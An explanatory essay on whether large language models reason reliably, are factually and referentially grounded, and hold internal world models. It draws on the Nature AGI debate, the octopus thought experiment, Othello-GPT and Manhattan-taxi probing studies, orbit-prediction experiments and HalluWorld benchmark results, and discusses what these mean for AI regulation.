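# Whether large language models reason reliably and are grounded in fact, and what follows for their regulation

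## What is disputed and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to make it useful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

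The same survey describes the abilities of these systems as "jagged". In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, while leading systems still made mistakes when counting objects in a picture. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. Critics take the failures as a sign that LLMs lack dependable reasoning, grounding in fact and any internal model of the world. Others take the successes as a sign of general intelligence. Legislators have to write rules before this dispute is settled, for systems that may turn out to be both powerful and unreliable.

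### From training text to an answer

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the training works. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The training software compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its nodes) to make that token slightly more probable in that context and the others slightly less probable. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had more than 100 billion weights and was trained this way on hundreds of billions of words. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Programmers don't enter rules of grammar or facts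 such as the capital of France, so if the trained network contains them, it is because they helped with prediction.

This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces what developers call a base model. In the next stage, post-training, developers may train the model on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the training software rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards may be based on the preferences of human raters or, in mathematics and programming, where this works well, on a program that checks whether the answer is correct.

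When a user types a question, the network computes the probabilities for the next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can produce different answers, and Bengio and colleagues list inconsistent outputs to identical inputs among the flaws of current systems. No step in this process checks the text against the facts, although developers often connect the model to a search engine or database that supplies relevant documents.

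A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained to write out intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before it answers. According to Quanta Magazine, the technique began in 2022 with prompting: LLMs answered simple logic and maths problems better when the prompt included worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model trained to do this without such a prompt. A reasoning model still generates text in the same loop, computing later tokens from text that includes the intermediate ones, but each answer takes more computing.

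Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and forced every line to fit, explaining that white sugar looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning model went through the lines, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. Reasoning models also do better on many harder problems, though researchers dispute whether the written steps cause the improvement.

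### Hallucination, grounding and world models

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a contract and the model adds a clause that the contract does not contain, the added clause is a hallucination even if such clauses are common. According to Bengio and colleagues, most experts agree that current systems cannot avoid false statements with very high reliability.

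People often say that hallucinating models lack "grounding", a word with several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, two of which are needed here. Referential grounding is the connection between words and the things they stand for, such as between the word "Paris" and the city. Epistemic grounding is the connection between words and a store of information. Their example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed blood infections by searching a collection of medical rules and facts. An LLM can have something similar if it retrieves documents from a database, or if its training has left enough information in its weights. Factual grounding is close to epistemic grounding but stricter, because it requires that true information or a given source support the model's statements.

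A model could have referential grounding without being factually accurate, or the reverse. The sentence "Paris is the capital of Germany" is a falsehood about Paris only if "Paris" refers to Paris, so a model whose words refer to things could still be wrong about everything. A railway's timetable program prints true sentences, but few people would say that the program means anything by them. An argument that LLMs' words refer to things would therefore not assure a lawyer that the precedents a chatbot cites are real. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) addresses the more philosophical question of how those words could refer at all. It argues that if LLMs have any referential grounding, it comes from people's long use of words to refer to things. This use has left patterns in text, which training turns into stable numerical relations inside the model.

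A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and of how they change, which a system uses to predict or act. A world model of chess would represent where every piece stands and how each move changes the position. A memorized list of openings is not a world model, even though it may produce the same first ten moves.

### Capability and reliability

A model that answers the same question correctly in seven of ten runs has the capability to answer it but is not reliable. Capability means what a system can do at least some of the time, under good conditions, while reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated runs, rewordings and conditions.

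How bad a 70% success rate is depends on what the user can do with the answers. If the runs are independent and the user can recognise a correct answer, three attempts will include at least one in 97% of cases (1 − 0.3³). If nobody checks the answers and all three have to be right, the chance falls to 34% (0.7³). A tester who scores the best of three attempts will therefore rate the same model much higher than a customer who relies on all three. Ten runs are also a small sample, and seven successes are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93% at the 95% confidence level. Repeating one wording also gives little evidence of what happens when the wording changes.

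Song, Han and Goodman (2026) draw a similar distinction in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. In some failures, the model does badly at a task however the tester presents it. In others, its performance looks adequate but drops when the tester makes small changes to the question. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models, exposes the first kind well but can miss the second entirely if it contains only one version of each question.

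### Three complaints that can be true separately

Sceptics often make three criticisms of LLMs at once: that they do not reason reliably, have no factual grounding and have no world model. Any one of these could be correct while the other two are mistaken. Reasoning here means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from each other.

A chess program might represent the position correctly and have accurate information about the rules and past games, but miscount a three-move exchange in some runs. It would lack only dependable reasoning. If it counted every exchange correctly but credited the winning line to a grandmaster who never played it, it would lack only factual grounding. MYCIN comes close to lacking only a world model. It applied its rules the same way each time to medical facts from experts, and nothing in that procedure required a representation of how an infection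 develops in the body.

One defect may well cause another. Song and colleagues cite researchers who trace weaknesses in basic cognitive skills to LLMs learning passively from text, without experience of a physical and social world. This hypothesis needs its own evidence, because failing a puzzle does not show that an LLM lacks a world model. The field's vocabulary does little to separate the defects. Song and colleagues count departures from factual correctness among "reasoning failures", which is convenient for a survey but merges two problems with different remedies. A search engine may help a model that has its facts wrong, but it will do little for one that draws faulty conclusions from the right documents.

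### The exchange in *Nature*

On 2 February 2026 *Nature* published a Comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They argued that current LLMs already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they described informally as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's summary for their university, they hold that general intelligence requires breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). It does not require perfection or mastery of everything, which no individual person has, and it need not exceed human ability. It also does not require a human-like design, since the human brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture.

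The four authors then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes adequate conversation, for which they could cite a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier consists of Olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that frontier models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

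They also answer objections, including two of the sceptical complaints. On hallucination, they reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases too, and nobody concludes that people lack intelligence. On world models, they reply, as quoted by a reader under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. This definition demands less than one that requires an internal representation. A system could meet it by correctly answering "what if" questions, however it arrived at the answers, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has a world model.

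Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argued in a short reply in *Nature* that the Comment has changed the standard for AGI. Marcus published a longer version in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The three do not dispute the scores or the correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, but they say AGI used to mean robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train on material that closely resembles the test. The three also cite medical studies in which models kept giving accurate answers after key inputs had been removed, yet became unstable when the data shifted slightly.

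This reflects a disagreement about how far behaviour counts as evidence. The reply cites a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new. In the three authors' view, this success does not imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the learned task. Loru and colleagues (2025) provide a more telling comparison. They had people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and the final ratings often agreed. Where the evidence was mixed, however, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the input flagged the uncertainty. Unlike the pigeon example, this comparison shows a difference in behaviour, so it counts against the Comment even by the Comment's own method.

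Other critics objected to the method itself. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced the claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that he sees behind much thinking about AI since Turing. In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argued that the comparison with people is lopsided because we do not know how human minds produce their behaviour, whereas we built LLMs and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. On his view, this explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. That conclusion seems premature, because we know the training procedure but mostly not what the network has learned in order to predict well, which could be anything from a store of memorised phrases to a general method. Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, concedes in Johnson's account that the builders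 of these systems do not understand why they succeeded.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "general intelligence" means. Marcus and his co-authors count reliability among its core properties, while Chen and his colleagues treat errors as compatible with it, as they are in people. The two sides could agree on the facts about a model that answers correctly in seven runs out of ten and still disagree about whether it has general intelligence.

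### Three ways for a law to reach an AI system

Suppose a hospital lets this seven-in-ten model answer questions about drug doses. A legislator could impose duties on the developer based on how capable the model is, regardless of where it is used. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It singles out those with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure directly, such laws often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, as a proxy.

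A law can also impose duties based on how a model is used. The hospital and its supplier would then have obligations because the system advises on doses, and a much weaker model in the same job would carry the same obligations. One statute can contain both kinds of rule, as the AI Act does.

The remaining route is liability, the rules on who pays after something has gone wrong. If a wrong dose harmed a patient, a court would determine whether the developer, the supplier, the hospital or the doctor had to pay. Bengio and colleagues group liability with insurance as a "negative" incentive, because the prospect of paying for harm gives companies a reason to invest in preventing it.

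## The octopus thought experiment: whether text alone can give words meaning

The best-known argument that LLMs lack referential grounding is a thought experiment about an octopus. It comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who objected when colleagues and journalists described models such as BERT and GPT-2 as "understanding" language.

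A and B, who both speak English, are stranded on separate islands. Each finds a telegraph, and they begin exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot observe the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then O grows lonely, cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place.

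The deception works at first, because most of the messages are small talk and a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O has never seen a coconut or a rope. But B often answered similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O doesn't know what any of these words stand for and cannot help. Bender and Koller say that A would discover the deception at this point if she survived the bear.

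They also gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" A longer prompt, in which a survivalist answers, produced advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. When they had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times, it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They argued that no pure language model could do such sums.

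### The argument and its origins

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window, which is not a piece of language. Recovering the intent often takes some guesswork about the situation. For example, a listener who hears that a photographer asked someone to "do a Napoleon" has to work out that this means posing with one hand inside the coat.

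With these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is the relation between linguistic forms and communicative intents, which are about things outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a system to learn that relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

The octopus and a second example, about software, are meant to make premise 3 plausible. Suppose developers train a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never show it what any program does. Asking it to execute a program then seems unfair, because the training data leave out what the test requires. Bender and Koller think the same is true of English. They argue that more text would not help, because people constantly have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely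 many replies.

The worry is older than LLMs. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is to explain how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning in themselves, rather than only for the people who interpret them. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up the word for "horse" would lead only to more Chinese words, never to a horse. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) illustrates his point with a book, whose symbols mean something to readers but nothing to the book itself. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, such as the features by which a system recognises horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this links one representation to another without explaining how the sensory ones come to be about horses.

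Bender and Koller also build on John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. Searle assumed that the answers could be as good as a Chinese speaker's, but Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

The argument became widely known through the phrase "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means involving chance), which compares an LLM to a bird that strings words together without intending anything by them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) repeats the premise that the training data are only form and explains why the output seems meaningful anyway. Readers automatically form an idea of who wrote a text and what that person believes and intends, and they do the same with generated text, so its coherence is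 "in the eye of the beholder". A reads intention into the octopus's message in this way when she takes "Cool idea, great job!" as praise for her catapult.

### Meaning from the relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill deny that meaning depends on a link to things outside language. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is no object to point to. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not seem to come from the objects it refers to. A stamp could be made of clear glass, or be larger than a house for mailing a very large package, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People who know the word would recognise all of these as stamps without having considered them before, because they know roughly that a stamp is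 something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, in this case payment, letters and delivery.

Text contains a great deal of evidence about such relations, so Piantadosi and Hill also have an answer to premise 3. They compare learning from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. This is possible because gravity produced the movement, just as human thought produced the text. They do not claim that LLMs have everything that people have. O's concept of a coconut lacks the coconut's appearance, much as people's concept of water once lacked its chemical composition, but the word still has meaning in both cases.

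Bender and Koller had already granted that neural networks learn which words are similar in meaning, and called this a weak reflection of meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise what seems to me a harder problem for conceptual role theory. Indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and their internal relations do not determine which one fits our world. If every colour word moved a third of the way round an idealised colour wheel, "red" would have the same neighbours as before but would pick out green.

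### Colour words and directions

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that such disputes call for studies of the models' representations and not only for thought experiments. She and Roma Patel had published such a study in 2022. They showed LLMs examples of colour words with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour on a screen (red is 255, 0, 0), then asked for the codes of colour words that were not among the examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that GPT-3 did well, which suggests that its representations of colour words are arranged in nearly the same way as the colours themselves. Abdou and colleagues (2021) also found a correspondence when they compared LLMs' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances reflect how different two colours look to people.

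Many web pages list colour codes, so GPT-3 might have memorised some of the answers. A second experiment by Patel and Pavlick is harder to explain by memorisation. They made small grids of text characters in which the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "north", and showed the models a few grids paired with their words. GPT-3 could apply the words to new grids, even rotated ones, and its mistakes were intuitive. Smaller models could not generalise to new grids.

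These results count against any version of premise 3 on which text contains no information about how the world is arranged. They are weaker evidence that a model's words refer to things in the world. An RGB code is a string of characters, and an octopus could learn to produce the right one without ever seeing a colour. Strikingly, a few examples are enough to fix the orientation of the colour wheel, but they fix it relative to numbers, not to anything red. Many models newer than GPT-3 also process images, so these experiments are now better evidence about what text contains than about the limits of current systems.

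### Reference through other people

Another reply is that words need referents but may be connected to them through other people's use of the words, which is also where *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* looks for the connection. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue, as *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises them, that LLMs trained on that community's texts may inherit reference in much the same way.

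Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. It must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and a process such as evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying that information was useful. The second condition is needed because representations can be wrong. Smoke without fire is not a mistake, because nothing selected smoke to indicate fire. But evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex to detect edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

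The two philosophers argue that LLMs can meet both conditions. People who perceive and act in the world write the training text, so the text indirectly carries information about the world. When developers then train a model to give accurate answers, the training preserves internal states that help it do so, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. More tentatively, they suggest that text prediction alone may be enough in some narrow domains, such as predicting legal moves in a board game.

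Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper on the Brains Blog, one reader objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This objection fails because the two philosophers explicitly make no claim about understanding. A second reader raised the better objection that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller so that they guide successful behaviour. If the account implies that the states of an oven's temperature control refer to heat, then reference is easy to achieve, and showing that LLMs have it would tell us little about their intelligence.

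### Images, tools and feedback

Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. Premise 2 is true of such a system by definition, but not of most chatbots today, which developers also train on ratings, checked answers and often images. They say that their argument does not cover training data that go beyond form. A system could conceivably learn meaning from such data, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend.

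How much images help depends largely on how they are used in training. In one of Bender and Koller's examples, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing connecting the two. It could not answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Captions supply that connection, but Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think they are enough, because a model might learn only how captions go with patterns of pixels. In their view, neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference.

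Tools make a difference mainly when they are part of the training. Bender and Koller concede that real Java code includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the expected outputs and could give a suitably equipped learner partial grounding. Reinforcement learning goes further when a checking program runs the model's code and rewards the model for the right result, because the reward then depends on what the code does. A search engine connected after training only adds text to the prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar distinction for robots. Attaching an already trained LLM to a robot gives its words no new reference, but newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics train on images, language, body positions and actions together, so success in acting on the world shapes their internal states.

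Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument relies mainly on human feedback, which varies in quality. A rater who looks up the date of a treaty rewards accuracy, but if a rater merely likes a confident tone, training will favour whatever internal states produce that tone.

### Meaning and error

*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which researchers in natural language processing split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Test scores alone cannot settle this question, just as they cannot settle the dispute over AGI.

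Two parts of the octopus argument survive the replies. The first, which Piantadosi and Hill accept, is that a system that has received only text cannot pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The second, about readers, is that A's satisfaction with "Cool idea, great job!" is poor evidence that O understood her, whichever theory of meaning is right.

We can't infer much from either point about how often a model will be wrong. Bender and Koller do predict that O's use of language will "eventually diverge" from that of a speaker who understands its meaning, but they don't say how soon or how often. GPT-2 illustrated the prediction well. By 2023, however, LLMs often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observed, and two years later models were solving olympiad problems. Strictly speaking, these successes don't refute an argument about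 pure string prediction, because the successful models had other training as well. But if the argument does not apply to those models, we can't use it to predict their errors either. Coelho Mollo and Millière also retell the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. In that version, O's messages lack meaning even if all of them are useful.

Grounding would not make a model accurate either, as the false sentence about Paris and Germany showed. B knows what sticks and bears are and might still recommend a useless weapon. To find out whether A should rely on B, on O or on an LLM, someone would have to check how often their advice works.

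## Othello boards and taxi routes: tests for an internal world model

A network might predict sequences well because it represents the situation behind them, or because it has learned many separate patterns that usually give the right answer. To tell these apart, researchers need a domain whose true state they know at every moment. Everyday English isn't such a domain, so they have mostly trained small networks from scratch on board games, street directions and simulated planets.

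### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player therefore has to know the current colour of discs that may have changed colour several times.

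For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "F4", and the network received no rules and no picture of a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

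The researchers used probes to find out how the network did this. As a network processes a sequence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate program trained to predict some fact from these activations, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. If the probe is accurate on positions outside its own training data, the activations contain information about the board. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares.

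Probes of the same kind were wrong about roughly 26% of squares when applied to an untrained copy of the network. That copy's activations also preserve some information about the moves, so a probe powerful enough to compute the board from such information by itself should have done well there too.

An accurate probe still doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square, then let the network finish its computation. If the network relies on this representation, it should predict moves that are legal on the altered board, including moves that were illegal before. Over 1,000 cases, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors when checked against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal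 game could produce, which is hard to explain by memorised patterns.

These probes had to be fairly complex, because linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced these errors to the labels. The linear probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right about 99.6% of squares. Since a linear probe can do very little computation itself, this is better evidence that the network had already computed the state of the board. The linear representation also made editing simple, because adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change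 "yours" to "mine".

The same study found that in the second half of a game, the network often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses a simpler method when the board is crowded and most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the representation and the simpler method.

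In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and repeated the test. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

### The taxi network's impossible Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reached a less favourable conclusion about networks trained on directions through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, computed routes between them, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east, north". Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks through the streets. All chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases when given a start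 and destination not in its training data.

Legal turns alone don't show that the networks have learned the map. In a regular grid of streets, going east and then north leads to the same corner as going north and then east. What a driver can do next depends only on where the car is, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same further directions after both routes. If it allows "north, north, west" after only one route, it is treating the same corner as two different places.

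A network should also tell different corners apart. Suppose one corner is two blocks south of a river and another is three blocks south. A driver can go north twice from either, so testing only the next turn would not reveal whether the network confuses them. The test would have to include a third "north", which is legal from the farther corner but leads into the river from the nearer one.

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. A model has recovered the map if, after every possible route, it allows exactly the continuations that the streets allow. In practice, a model allows a continuation if it gives each turn in it a probability above 1%. A model that is perfect at every next turn meets this definition, but one that is nearly perfect may be far from meeting it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has 1,000 rows and is played until the board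 is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

The taxi networks did much worse on these tests than on single turns:

| Routes used in training | Probe finds the current corner | Same-corner test | Different-corner test | Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours |
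|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest routes in varying traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The different-corner column gives the share of continuations that truly distinguish between corners and that the network also treated as distinguishing. A probe could read the taxi's location in at least 91% of cases from networks that failed the other tests badly, so a successful probe does not by itself show that a network has a coherent map. This also matters for interpreting the probe results for Othello-GPT.

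Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed street maps from the networks' routes. Their software added a new street only when it could not trace a route along real ones. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, they introduced random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

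In the detour test, the software sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. With detours at 1% of turns, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time with detours at 75% of turns.

The same-corner test is very strict, because one mismatch among 30 sampled continuations fails a pair of routes. If continuations averaged 50 turns and mismatches were independent, a network with one mismatch in about 2,000 turns would fail half the time. The random-walk network's score of 50% therefore does not mean that half of its map is wrong. The shortest-route network's trouble with detours is stronger evidence of a defect, because a navigation system would have to handle them.

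Training data seem to make a large difference. Othello-GPT, which was trained on random games, scored 98% or more on all of Vafa and colleagues' tests. A second network, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, scored zero on the same-position test and rarely finished a legal game once 10% of its moves were replaced. Strong players make few bad moves and shortest routes include few of the possible turns, so these data contain few examples of what follows an unusual move or turn. The random data sets were also much larger, but size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the varying-traffic network was trained on about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network and did no better.

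### Orbits without Newton's law

A third group of experiments concerns physics. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets as moving in ellipses and could predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of attraction, F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applies beyond orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler could, also learns Newton's law.

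Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict forces, giving it the correct force at only a small share of points. This should be easy for a network that already represents masses and distances in a Newtonian way, but this network predicted forces poorly even for our own solar system.

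To see what rule the network was following, researchers used software to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and did not depend on distance. The same software recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

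The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and the network arguably needed only Kepler's geometry, not forces. That would explain why it did not find Newton's law, but not why, in a more general test, it made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in similar ones. A planet's state includes its position and velocity.

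*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the reason for the failure remained unclear. Researchers had already recovered the law of gravity in 2023 from a different kind of neural network, which had Newton's laws of motion built into its design, so the failure is not a limit of neural networks in general.

The 2025 study also tested networks on Othello, with mixed results. After a little extra training on arbitrary labels for board positions, the networks often treated different boards alike if the same moves were legal on them. This suggests they kept only as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. However, when trained to identify which colour had more discs, a network that had already learned to predict moves reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for one that had not, which suggests it had some useful information about the board. Whether a network appears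 to have a model of the board thus depends partly on the new task used to test it.

### What frontier models get wrong about simulated worlds

The largest taxi network had 1.5 billion weights. Like the orbit network, it learned from one kind of sequence and could not write out intermediate steps. Frontier models are far larger, learn from many sources and usually produce a chain of thought, so we cannot assume they fail as often or in the same places.

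Some of these studies did include general LLMs. In the taxi study, GPT-4 solved all of a set of seating puzzles for three people. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating plans, its judgements about further clues were consistent in only 21% of cases. In the orbit study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 10 force values for each of five solar systems and had to fill in the other 440. They mostly did badly, but they were not told that the numbers were forces, so the result shows at most that they failed to recognise that Newton's law applied. All of these models are now at least a year old.

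Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, provide more recent evidence. They asked models about worlds whose true state a program records and counted every answer that contradicted that state as a hallucination, which treats hallucination as a failure of world modelling. The worlds were small grids with doors, fires and floods, chess positions, and long records of an agent's work in a Linux terminal. The table gives the share of wrong answers for four models, three of them with extended thinking (a chain of thought):

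| Model | Grid worlds | Chess | Terminal | Cause and effect in grid worlds | Uncertainty in the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 23.1% |
| o3 (thinking) | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 26.0% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 25.2% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% | 29.0% | 47.1% |

In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of questions wrong when the answer was directly in view and about a quarter wrong when it had to work out the consequences of an action. The uncertainty questions tested whether a model would report that the terminal record did not contain the answer.

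Some results on individual levels were odd in ways the averages don't show. On a level that required predicting which tiles a flood would leave passable, Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes, while o3 was wrong 43% of the time. On another level, Opus made more errors with an accurate notice board explaining the rules (42%) than without one (28%). A system with a coherent model of the grid should not do worse after reading a true description of it.

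In chess, GPT-5.5 was wrong 48% of the time without extended thinking and 0.3% of the time with it. Part of this gap may come from token limits, since models without thinking could write only 256 tokens while the others had about 16,000 for thinking. Still, the gap suggests that GPT-5.5 can track a chess position much better when it can write things down. In the grid worlds, though, thinking raised Opus's error rate on cause and effect from 20% to 25%.

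These rates probably overstate how often the same models would be wrong in ordinary work, because Liu and colleagues deliberately built difficult situations. They kept only the terminal questions that the LLM writing them had rated as hard. But a similar pattern appears in a 2026 benchmark of physical tasks, cited in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models in text. Frontier models scored near chance at reasoning several steps ahead, while people were highly accurate.

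### Looking inside Claude

HalluWorld measures only answers. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of what happens inside Claude, the company's own LLM. They introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how an internal activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it has not yet done so. The researchers call the set of these representations the J-space.

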